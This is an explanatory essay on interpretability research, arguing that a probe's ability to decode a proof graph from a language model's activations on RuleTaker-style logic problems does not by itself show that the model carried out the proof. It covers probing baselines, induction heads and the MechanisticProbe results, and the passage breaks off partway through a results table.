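# Why a proof graph decoded from a language model does not show that the model carried out the proof

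## Logic problems, proof graphs and probes

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Such models answer many questions that seem to need several steps of deduction, but a correct answer does not show whether the network carried out those steps. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have tried to look for the steps directly. They give a model a small logic problem whose proof they know, record the numbers the network produces while processing it, and train a second, much simpler program to predict the proof from those numbers. These predictions are often accurate. It is less clear what they show about the model, because the prompt (the text the model receives) contains all the facts and rules, and the proof consists largely of them.

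### Facts, rules and a query

The usual format for these problems comes from RuleTaker, a dataset that Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. A program randomly generates between one and sixteen facts and between one and nine if-then rules about people or animals with arbitrary attributes, and turns them into templated English. The facts and rules together are called the theory. The program then adds a statement, called the query, for the model to judge true or false. General knowledge doesn't help, because facts such as "Alan is blue" are made up for the problem. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) kept the format and supplied all possible proofs for every provable answer, so people who want to compare a network's internals with a known proof tend to use its dataset.

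A statement counts as true if the theory states it, or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all true. Everything else counts as false. Logicians call this convention the closed-world assumption, and it gives "false" a slightly odd meaning: no proof exists, whether or not anything in the theory speaks against the statement. (ProofWriter also has an open-world version, with "unknown" as a third answer.)

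A small problem of this kind will serve as the running example:

- Fact: Erin is cold.
- Rule 1: If someone is cold then they are rough.
- Rule 2: If someone is rough then they are white.
- Rule 3: If someone is young then they are kind.
- Rule 4: If someone is kind then they are tall.
- Query: Erin is white.

Erin is cold, so by rule 1 she is rough, and by rule 2 she is therefore white. The answer is "true". Rules 3 and 4 never apply, because neither the facts nor the rules imply that Erin is young. If the query had been "Erin is tall", the answer would have been "false", even though no sentence in the text contradicts it. Clark and colleagues grade questions by depth, the number of successive rule applications in the shallowest proof. "Erin is white" has depth two, while "Erin is cold" has depth zero because it is already in the text.

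This problem has two graphs, and much of the later dispute depends on distinguishing them. The premise graph has the five given sentences as its nodes, with an edge from one sentence to another when the conclusion of the first matches a condition of the second. An edge runs from the fact to rule 1, because both mention being cold. Another runs from rule 1 to rule 2 through "rough", and a third runs from rule 3 to rule 4 through "kind", even though neither of those last two rules ever fires. The graph therefore consists of two unconnected chains, one of three sentences and one of two.

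The proof graph contains only what derives the query, intermediate conclusions included:

Erin is cold → rule 1 → Erin is rough → rule 2 → Erin is white

This graph follows Tafjord and colleagues' definition. An edge from a fact to a rule means that the fact helps to satisfy the rule's condition, and an edge from a rule to a fact means that the fact follows from the rule, so facts and rules alternate along every branch. Compared with the premise graph, this one leaves out rules 3 and 4 and adds two statements. "Erin is white" appears in the prompt only as a question, and "Erin is rough" does not appear there at all, so someone or something has to derive it.

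In this example the proof graph is a single line. A rule with two conditions, such as "if someone is young and round then they are kind", would join two branches. A proof graph shaped like a tree is often called a proof tree. In larger theories, the same statement can also have many proofs. Some questions in ProofWriter's deepest set have more than 3,000 possible proofs.

The two standard procedures for finding a proof are forward chaining and backward chaining. Forward chaining starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the running example, it derives "Erin is rough", then "Erin is white", then stops. Backward chaining starts from the query and looks for a rule that would establish it. Erin is white if she is rough (rule 2), and she is rough if she is cold (rule 1), which the theory states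 as a fact. If the query were "Erin is tall", backward chaining would go back through "kind" to "young", find no fact or rule that establishes "young", and return "false" under the closed-world assumption. Both procedures produce the same proof graph for "Erin is white", so the graph shows which statements support which, but not the order in which they were found.

A model can also write out its forward chaining. One of the systems that Tafjord and colleagues built writes down one new conclusion at a time, adds it to the theory and runs again until no conclusion is left, so readers can inspect every intermediate step. It is harder to tell how a model reached its answer when it reads the theory and the query and outputs only "true". Clark and colleagues trained a model of that sort to about 99% accuracy. They claimed that it could reproduce the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner,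 but left open whether it was "reasoning" or even what that would mean for a neural network. Probing is an attempt to answer the question they left open.

### Hidden states, attention weights and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so the vector at each position changes from layer to layer while carrying forward what earlier layers added. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model converts the hidden state at the final position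 after the last layer into probabilities for the next token, such as "true" or "false".

Information moves between positions through attention. Every layer contains several attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to every pair of positions *i* and *j* where *j* is no later than *i*:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the head computes from the hidden states at the two positions, using matrices learned in training. The weights for a given position *i* are positive and add up to one. The head multiplies a transformed copy of each earlier hidden state by its weight and adds the sum to position *i*. An attention weight thus measures position *j*'s share in what the head adds to position *i*, but not how much that contribution matters. As Ferrando and colleagues point out,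 the weight leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies, so a large weight on a very small vector still adds very little. "Activations" refers to both hidden states and attention weights.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a model's activations, while the model itself stays frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the model and the probe as two functions. The model *f* turns an input *x* into an output and produces intermediate results $f_l(x)$ at layer *l*, and the probe *g* takes $f_l(x)$ and predicts a property *z*. In the running example, *z* might be whether rule 2 belongs to the proof, or whether an edge of the proof graph joins two given statements. The simplest probes are linear and do little more than take a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Every probe learns from examples labeled with the right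 answers. For proof graphs, a conventional logic program produces those answers by solving each problem beforehand.

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Belinkov imagines a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One comparison is the untrained baseline, which applies the same probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights. Such baselines can score surprisingly well, and Belinkov reports that a probe can decode a good deal even from random features. A random network still gives different words different vectors and mixes them across positions, so traces of the input survive.

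The other comparison is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. For part-of-speech tagging (noun, verb and so on), they gave each word the same random tag wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one more layer reached 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so nearly all of its success could have come from its capacity to memorise.

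Papers do not always distinguish between these terms. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls its randomly initialised model "the control task", although that model is an untrained baseline in the sense above. The difference matters because an untrained baseline shows how much the input and the architecture supply before any training, while a control task shows how much the probe can memorise.

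Neither is designed to detect when a trained model encodes its prompt very well and the probe works out the rest from that encoding. Hewitt and Liang note at the start of their paper that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless encoding of the input. This difficulty applies to proof graphs because the theory and the query together determine which proofs exist.

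### The disputed argument

Hou and colleagues recovered proof trees from attention weights, and Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, recovered proof graphs from hidden states. The inference that such results invite has a simple form:

1. A probe can recover the proof graph from the model's activations.
2. The model answers the query correctly.
3. Therefore the model derived the answer along that graph.

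Hou and colleagues come close to stating it outright when they write that their probe's success suggests that, at least in many cases, "the LM indeed is going through a process of multi-step reasoning". Both teams also ran interventions, so neither argument rests on these premises alone, but both depend heavily on them.

The conclusion also needs an assumption that the list leaves out, that derivation is the best explanation for why the proof graph can be decoded. If the network did pass from "Erin is cold" through "Erin is rough" to "Erin is white", we would expect its activations to show traces of that path. But we would also expect a successful probe if the activations recorded the premises and the probe worked out the proof from that record. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. A record of the premises is syntactic,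 in that it encodes the words of the prompt and their arrangement, and the probe does the inference. Similarly, a program could read a scanned image of the running example, solve the problem and print the proof graph with perfect accuracy, but this would not show that the image had deduced anything.

Defenders of probing can fairly object that the comparison with a scan has a limit. A linear probe is far too weak to read a scanned page and run a theorem prover on it, so if the probe succeeds, the network must already have arranged its record so that related sentences are somehow marked as related. The rival explanation works only if matching words and sentence patterns can produce this much organisation, without any step that establishes what is true of Erin. Whether matching can do this depends on how much of the proof graph is already visible in the premise graph.

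Premise 2 adds less support than it seems to, because correct answers are compatible with many procedures, some of which fail when the problems change. Clark and colleagues trained one model only on questions of depth zero and one. It scored 99.8% on new questions of that kind but 36.8% on questions of depth two, which is worse than guessing. A model trained on questions up to depth three scored 97.6% on questions of depth five, so the failure is not inevitable. But we could not have distinguished the two models by a high score on the kind of problem they were trained on.

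The argument involves three claims that are easy to confuse: that information is present in the activations, that the model computed it, and that the model uses it. For example, the information that Erin is rough is present if a probe can predict it from the activations better than the relevant baseline. The model computed it if the network itself combined the fact with rule 1 to produce a state that represents Erin's being rough, and would not have produced that state if the fact had been "Erin is young" instead. The model uses it if changing that state changes the answer.

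An ordinary probe establishes only that information is present in a model. Belinkov quotes an early probing study which spoke of a network "computing certain information, or merely keeping track of it", and one would expect a probe to extract the information in either case. He also describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which some linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a probe can properly be used to show that information is present, but not to claim that the model relies on it. They also warn about probes that read attention patterns, since attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

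Showing that a model uses a fact does not show that the model derived it either. Any model that has read the prompt properly has "Erin is cold" in its activations, and a model that answers the query by deduction must use that fact, but it copied the fact from the first line. If an experimenter erased the fact from the activations and the answer changed, that would show that the model depends on its premises, but a model using a crude shortcut might depend on them too.

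## What the prompt reveals about a proof before anything is derived

How much of a proof the prompt reveals depends on which property of the proof a probe has to predict, such as whether a sentence is a fact or a rule, which sentence leads to which, whether a rule matters to the query, or whether a statement follows at all. Predicting any of these might count as "recovering the proof", but most of them can be predicted without proving anything.

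### Probe targets ranked by what they depend on

In the table below, *R* stands for the rules, *F* for the facts, *q* for the query, and *g* for some function, different in each row. The last column gives the labels after changing "Erin is cold" to "Erin is young" in the running example.

| Target | Depends on | Running example | With "Erin is young" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement type | the form of the sentence | one fact, four rules | unchanged |
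| Adjacency of two rules | *g(R)* | rule 1 → rule 2, rule 3 → rule 4 | unchanged |
| Position in a chain | *g(R)* | rules 1 and 3 come first, rules 2 and 4 second | unchanged |
| Relevance to the query | *g(R, q)* | rules 1 and 2 | unchanged |
| Provability | *g(R, F)* | Erin is cold, rough, white | Erin is young, kind, tall |

Comparing words is enough for every row except provability. A sentence with "if" in it is a rule. Two of the twelve ordered pairs of rules are adjacent, meaning that the premise graph joins them. Counting these links gives a rule's position in its chain. Searching backward from "white" finds the relevant rules, 2 and 1, and stops there because no rule ends in "cold". The search doesn't use the fact, so it would select the same two rules if the fact were that Erin is young, even though "Erin is white" would then be false and have no proof.

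Provability is the only label in the table that changes when the fact is edited. The rules stay the same, but different statements about Erin become provable, so assigning this label requires combining *F* with *R*.

Probes are often trained to predict whether a rule belongs to the proof, which requires both that the rule is relevant and that its conditions hold. In the running example, the relevant rules are exactly the rules in the proof, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting relevance alone. If we added a fifth rule, "If someone is young then they are rough," the backward search would select it too, but the proof wouldn't use it because Erin isn't young. When a dataset has few rules like this, a high score is much weaker evidence that the probe detects more than relevance. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the study of grammar.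 Many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe that seems to detect the category may only be identifying the word.

### Stored links and composed links

The boundary between reading and reasoning is less clear than the ranking makes it seem. Every rule in the running example has a single condition, and with such rules, deriving what follows from a fact is the same as following a path.

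A little algebra shows this. Let $A$ be a matrix with a row and a column for each of the six attributes, where $A_{uv} = 1$ if the theory contains the rule "if someone is *u* then they are *v*". Four entries are 1, one for each rule. Let $f$ be a row vector with a 1 for each attribute that a stated fact gives to Erin, here only "cold". The attributes that are provable of Erin are then the nonzero entries of

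$$f + fA + fA^2 + \dots$$

The term $f$ gives "cold", $fA$ gives "rough" and $fA^2$ gives "white". The sum contains no separate deduction step, so for these problems graph search from the facts is the deduction. A critic of probing therefore can't dismiss a network that gets from "cold" through "rough" to "white" as doing mere graph search.

It is more defensible to distinguish stored links from composed ones. A stored link is one that a single sentence states, such as cold → rough, or one that a single repeated word establishes between two sentences. The matrix $A^2$ contains the composed links cold → white and young → tall, which no sentence in the prompt states. An encoding that marks the two occurrences of "rough" as the same word contains all the information needed to derive cold → white, but the link has not yet been derived.

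This distinction does not match the table's divisions. A procedure has to go through rule 2 to mark rule 1 as relevant to "white", so it composes links even though it ignores the facts. It arrives at a general conditional, that anyone who is cold is white. This is backward chaining without the last step, which is to check whether "Erin is cold" is a stated fact. A network that worked out relevance internally would have done most of a proof. But the probe may compose the links instead, if the network supplies the stored links in a convenient form.

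A dataset with many two-condition rules is a better test of whether a model has derived anything than one made of simple chains. The word "young" links "Erin is young" to the rule "if someone is young and round then they are kind", but the rule applies only if Erin is also round. A model that only followed matching words would predict "kind" too often.

### Why decodability comes cheap

A network with fixed weights computes its activations from the prompt alone, and a logic program can compute every label in the table from the same prompt. We should therefore expect some probe, if it is powerful enough, to recover the labels from the activations.

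Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this precise. Let $S$ be a sentence and $T$ a label. The information that the sentence carries about the label is

$$I(T; S) = H(T) - H(T \mid S)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(T \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the sentence. Processing a sentence can't add information about the label, so the activations contain at most $I(T; S)$. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so they contain no less either. The two amounts are equal. Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT, an early transformer, but the proof doesn't rely on anything specific to it.

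They were writing about grammatical labels, which may stay uncertain even after someone has read the sentence. In a logic problem, the prompt completely determines the labels, so $H(T \mid S) = 0$ and the activations contain all the information about which statements are provable. The same is true of a network with random weights, provided it gives different prompts different activations.

The argument applies to the activations taken together, so some labels may not be available at every position. If the query comes last, a left-to-right model computes the hidden states at rule 1 without access to the query, so they can't encode whether rule 1 is relevant to it. A probe for relevance must also use hidden states from a later position.

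Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train, since in terms of information there is no difference between finding structure in the activations and learning the task. Their own measurements suggest why this view is incomplete. They compared BERT with fastText, a method that gives each word one vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT provided at most about 12% more information than fastText. For parts of speech, BERT did better in five languages, but its estimated advantage was negative in the other six, reaching −4.2% in Turkish. A negative value is impossible in theory, because BERT's activations determine which word is present and hence its fastText vector. The researchers attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, which kept the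 probes from extracting information that was present. They recommended that the field study "ease of extraction" but did not define it.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) defines usable information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer can use. The usable information that the activations carry about a label is the amount by which access to them lowers the average log loss of the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to an opponent who can't break the code. Decrypting the message greatly increases its usable information without adding any mutual information.

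If a linear probe succeeds on a logic problem, the network has done some of the processing, but we don't know how much it did and how much the probe did. The network might have marked matching words and left the probe to combine those marks into a verdict on each rule, or it might have composed cold → white itself and left the probe little to do. The probe could score well in either case. A variant of the measure in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) comes closer to separating these cases. It gives the usable information that the activations provide beyond some other variable. If that variable were a list of all word matches in the prompt, a value near zero for proof membership would mean that the probe had found little beyond the premise graph.

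### How attention links one rule to the next

Attention can easily mark matching words. If a head's matrices turn two occurrences of a word into vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ that align closely, the later occurrence will put a large weight on the earlier one. Interpretability researchers call such a head a duplicate-token head, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) lists four in the model it examines. In the running example, such a head would connect "rough" in rule 2 directly to "rough" at the end of rule 1.

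A better-known mechanism takes two layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated patterns: if B followed A earlier in the text, they raise the probability of B when A appears again. Two layers are necessary, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, because B and the second A have nothing in common to begin with. Applied to the two rules, the mechanism would run as follows:

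1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies material from each token to the position after it. The full stop that ends rule 1 now carries a trace of "rough".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the word "rough" in rule 2 gives a large weight to positions that carry a trace of "rough", and hence to that full stop.
3. The head copies part of the full stop's hidden state into the hidden state at "rough" in rule 2.

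The full stop follows the whole of rule 1, so its hidden state may contain a summary of the rule. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) reports that in the first layer of transformers that handled chains of linked items, each comma attended to the two items before it and recorded them in its hidden state. If the full stop did the same with "cold" and "rough", rule 2 would now carry a pointer to its predecessor.

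Nothing in this sequence concerns Erin. The same heads would link rule 3 to rule 4 through "kind", although neither rule applies to her, and they would link rule 1 to rule 2 even if she were young. A probe with access to their attention weights could recover which rules are linked even if no conclusion had been computed in the network.

The walk-through shows what such heads could do with a logic problem, not what they have been observed to do. Barez and colleagues report that removing induction heads impairs learning from the prompt in small models without other components, but that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. Matching can also be part of reasoning. If a further layer carried "cold" from the middle of rule 2 to "white" at its end, the network would have composed a link, and a similar chain that started at "Erin is cold" would be a derivation. The hidden states would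 then have to differ between the two prompts in a counterfactual pair, whereas a single round of matching between the rules gives the same result for both.

### A graph in the hidden states and the use a model makes of it

Experiments with arbitrary graphs show how much structure a model's activations can reflect after it reads a list of links. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving from each word to one of its neighbours, and gave the list of words to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The prompt never described the grid, but the model had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word.

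The researchers averaged each word's hidden states over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough text, the plot for layer 26 looked like the grid. They found rings and hexagonal lattices in the same way. To put a number on the resemblance they used the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the average states $h_i$ and $h_j$ of words that are neighbours on the graph:

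$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues took this to mean that the model first learns the structure and then uses it. As a preliminary test, they shifted the hidden state of the current word to another word's location in the plot. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases on the grid and 61% on the ring, compared with 17% and 20% without the shift.

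Arditi gave a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so a previous-token head that mixes each word with its predecessor mixes it with a neighbour on the grid. To see whether this is enough, Arditi gave each word a random vector $e_i$ and applied one step of mixing over its set of neighbours $N(i)$:

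$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

The mixed vectors showed the grid when plotted, while the random ones showed no pattern. In Llama itself, accuracy (the probability the model gave to valid neighbours) was about 0.90. It fell to about 0.40 when Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads and to about 0.30 when he switched off the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Switching off 32 random heads lowered it only to 0.85. The grid disappeared from the plot only when the previous-token heads were off. Arditi acknowledges a gap in the account, because previous-token heads work from the start of the text but the grid appears late.

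However, the grid is probably not just a by-product. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), erased the three directions that contained most of it, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Erasing three random directions left accuracy at 89.7%. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), argue that the same model infers the overall structure as well as copying links. When they interleaved walks on a grid and a ring over the same 16 words, both shapes appeared in the hidden states, in separate directions. They also copied the final hidden state from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. In the late layers, this raised the probability of grid neighbours, including pairs that had never occurred in the ring prompt. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the grid prompt was a 1,400-token walk, which would have contained almost every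 pair, so the copied state could have included stored links.

In this task a valid next word is always one stored link away. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use the graph for anything else. They call a representation inert in a given context if a probe can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response. They mainly tested Google's Gemma 3, at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-13B from the Allen Institute for AI. Using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words, they first confirmed that the hidden states come to reflect the graph.

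They then varied only where the walk appeared. In one condition, it began the model's own reply, which the model had to continue. In the other, it was in the user's message with an instruction to predict the next word, and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. Over 1,000 assignments of words to places, the models reliably named a valid neighbour when the walk was in their reply but struggled when it was in the user's message, even when it was extended to 1,500 tokens. The hidden states reflected the graph about equally well in both conditions, and slightly better when the walk was in the user's message.

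A second task came closer to composition. After a walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule that maps each word to the word one or two places below it on the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Words two places apart never follow each other in the walk, so the two-step rule requires a composed link. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right with either rule. Lepori and colleagues calculate that picking a random neighbour from the walk would score 33% on the one-step rule, but they give no baseline for the two-step rule. The two-step prompt contained six of the eight possible examples, which use twelve of the sixteen words, and the query is a thirteenth. A model that guessed among the remaining three would also be right a third of the time, without knowing anything about the grid.

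When the prompt listed the coordinates of each word, some models scored above 75%, so they could learn the rule from examples. Without the coordinates, they lacked a usable version of the grid. The hidden states of words in the examples also reflected the grid less well than those of the same words in the walk. Some of the failure may therefore come from structure that never reached the place where the model needed it, rather than from structure that was present but unused.

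Larger models did better but still did not solve the task. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Some of them had moderate success on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models scored close to 100% once the prompt described the grid explicitly.

These experiments show that a model can make little use of a graph that is plainly visible in its hidden states, but not that this happens with logic problems. A RuleTaker-style theory states each link in its own sentence, which makes it more like the prompts with coordinates, where the models did well, than like a random walk. A model may well use the premise graph of such a theory. Even then, recovering the graph with a probe wouldn't show whether the model had combined its links to reach a conclusion.

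## Recovering a proof tree from attention weights

The claim that a language model's internals reveal its proof of a logic problem goes back to a paper Hou and colleagues presented at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in December 2023. They asked whether models answer multi-step questions from memory or by working through the steps. They assumed that a model that works through the steps would contain a "reasoning tree", and they built a probe called MechanisticProbe to recover that tree from attention weights.

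They tried it on three tasks. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had to find the *k*-th smallest number in a list. LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, had to judge ProofWriter statements true or false and answer multiple-choice science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC).

### From attention weights to a tree

A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads that reads $T$ tokens produces $L \times H \times T^2$ attention weights. For LLaMA and a prompt of 100 tokens, that means millions of numbers. The team wanted a probe too simple to learn the task itself, so they first reduced this mass of weights:

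1. They kept only the weights with which the last token attends to earlier ones, because the last token's final hidden state produces the answer.
2. They averaged over all the heads in a layer.
3. For LLaMA, where a statement has several tokens, they reduced each statement to one value. The whole question took the place of the last token.
4. Also for LLaMA, they discarded layers whose attention the model could do without. Working mainly from the top down, they removed attention from one layer after another as long as the total loss of accuracy stayed under 5%.

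In the notation used earlier, where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, the third step computes for each statement *s* and question *Q*

$$w(s) = \max_{i \in Q} \; \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{j \in s} a_{ij}$$

The fourth step removed 13 of LLaMA's 32 layers for ProofWriter when the model had four solved examples in its prompt, and 18 when the team had fine-tuned it (trained it further on the task). Accuracy fell by about 2% in both cases. For the version with four examples, the probe then has 19 numbers per statement, one for each remaining layer, that measure how strongly the question attends to that statement. It has no weights between two statements of the theory, so if an induction head in LLaMA linked rule 2 back to rule 1, the probe would not detect it.

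The probe therefore has to recover the tree without looking at its edges, which it does with two classifications. The first decides whether each statement is useful, meaning that it belongs to the tree. For the second, the researchers supply the statements that are truly useful, and the probe predicts each one's height above the bottom of the tree. In these tasks, a tree has at most one node at each height above zero, so the heights determine its shape. In the running example, whose first three sentences come from an appendix to the paper, the fact "Erin is cold" has height 0, rule 1 has height 1 and rule 2 has height 2.

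Unlike the proof graph defined earlier, this tree contains only sentences from the prompt, so it has no node for the intermediate conclusion "Erin is rough". Even a perfect score would not show that the model had represented that conclusion.

Both classifiers use the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the most common label among the stored cases that resemble it most. The team scored them with macro-F1. F1 combines two shares for each class, the share of the probe's picks that are correct and the share of the true members that it finds, and macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes. They then compared the result with an untrained baseline:

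$$S = \frac{F_{\text{model}} - F_{\text{untrained}}}{1 - F_{\text{untrained}}}$$

A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than a random network's, and 1 means perfect recovery. The published values are multiplied by 100. For example, a macro-F1 of 57.34 against an untrained baseline of 48.40 gives 8.94/51.60 = 0.1733, which is published as 17.33. Usefulness and height have separate scores.

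### Finding the *k*-th smallest number

Each list contained sixteen random numbers, each a single token for GPT-2. The tree has two levels, with the *k* smallest numbers at the bottom and the *k*-th smallest, which is the answer, at the top. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each *k* from 1 to 8, training each copy on 980,000 lists. Without fine-tuning, the model got every answer wrong.

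| *k* | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Usefulness, fine-tuned | Usefulness, original | Height, fine-tuned | Height, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.63 | 92.94 | 7.09 | – | – |
| 2 | 99.42 | 93.71 | 5.88 | 98.05 | 20.65 |
| 3 | 98.23 | 91.62 | 13.48 | 95.76 | 13.59 |
| 4 | 94.89 | 88.34 | 20.73 | 92.52 | 8.04 |
| 5 | 93.38 | 87.54 | 24.15 | 88.17 | 13.81 |
| 6 | 92.62 | 86.89 | 24.82 | 95.06 | 11.18 |
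| 7 | 91.37 | 76.61 | 25.87 | 91.56 | below 1 |
| 8 | 91.29 | 78.73 | 22.30 | 93.93 | 1.06 |

The two scores also rise at different points in the network. When Hou and colleagues gave the probe only the first few of GPT-2's twelve layers, it already identified the useful numbers well, but it couldn't identify the answer among them until layer 10. In plots of the average attention, the lower layers attend to the *k* smallest numbers and the upper layers to the *k*-th. The team concluded that the model first finds the *k* smallest numbers and then selects the *k*-th from them.

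This is the paper's best evidence, because a probe can't get the label from sentence patterns. Whether a number is the fifth smallest depends on how all sixteen numbers compare, and nothing in the prompt's wording marks it. A harder version of the task also fits the two-step account. With 64 numbers and *k* up to 32, accuracy fell gradually from nearly 100% to about 15%. The usefulness score stayed above 30 throughout, while the height score dropped to zero at around *k* = 20, as expected if the second step failed first.

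Some of the success may come from a cruder feature than rank, though. For *k* = 8, the useful numbers are the smaller half of the list. A fixed cut-off at the median of all possible numbers would classify about 90% of the list correctly without comparing any two numbers in it, and the probe's macro-F1 before normalisation was 89.31. For *k* = 2, a fixed cut-off would reach a macro-F1 of only about 86, against the probe's 96.77, so the attention there probably reflects comparisons. The height score is also less informative than it looks, because GPT-2 has to output one of the numbers in its prompt, and late attention to that number may be how it copies the answer, regardless of how it found it.

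The original GPT-2's attention contained some information about the tree, even though the model could not solve the task. Its usefulness scores reached 25.87, and in layer 11 it often attended slightly more to the largest number in the list.

### Do the weights matter to the answer?

By 2023, researchers had argued for years about whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly examined recurrent networks with an added attention layer. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads text one word at a time. Jain and Wallace found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of each word's importance. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction.

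Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this second test was too permissive. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each input while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, whereas a real model has to use one procedure to produce the weights for all inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. A simpler classifier guided by the resulting weights did worse than one guided by the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded only that Jain and Wallace had not ruled out attention as an explanation, and that the answer depends on what one wants from an explanation.

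MechanisticProbe requires only a regular relation between attention weights and proof trees across many problems. The weights don't have to explain individual predictions, and the relation could exist even if they had no effect on the answer. Hou and colleagues acknowledged that the information "might be accidentally encoded but not actually used by the LM", and addressed this possibility with an intervention on GPT-2.

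For each attention head, they used entropy to measure whether its average attention concentrated on numbers of a particular rank or at a particular position in the list. Entropy is low when a few items receive most of the weight. They then removed heads in order, starting with the most concentrated. Accuracy dropped a lot when they removed the 10% of heads most focused on rank, but changed little when they removed the 40% most focused on position. For *k* = 1, removing even the 90% most focused on position did not reduce accuracy much.

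So GPT-2 uses heads that are sensitive to rank, which a probe alone could not establish. But this doesn't show that the model reasons "following the reasoning tree", as the team concluded. Every method of finding the *k*-th smallest number has to take in the sizes of the numbers, including methods that don't first select the *k* smallest, and pruning the heads that do this would break all of them. The team also didn't use the tree's two levels to choose the heads, so the test can't show that the model passes from one level to the other. They reasoned that pruning the rank-sensitive heads would change the probe scores, but in the results they reported, they compared accuracy instead.

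They did not repeat the test with LLaMA. The closest they came was removing layers during preparation, which showed that LLaMA can do without attention in its top thirteen layers on ProofWriter. This helps locate the attention LLaMA needs, but doesn't show whether that attention follows a proof.

### Facts and rules in ProofWriter

The ProofWriter results cover only problems whose tree has depth 0 or 1, about 70% of the data, and the analysis used a sample of 1,024 test problems. At depth 0 the answer is already in the theory, and at depth 1 it follows from a single rule. In the paper's example of a ProofWriter problem, Bob likes rabbits, is therefore kind, and is therefore not dangerous. That problem needs two rules, so it would not have been in the sample.

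The table below gives the results for depth 1 by the number of statements in the theory. The untrained columns contain macro-F1 before normalisation, and the other score columns contain normalised scores. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 100% throughout.

| Statements | Accuracy, four examples | Usefulness, untrained | Usefulness, four examples | Usefulness, fine-tuned | Height, untrained | Height, four examples | Height, fine-tuned |
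|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.81 | – | – | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
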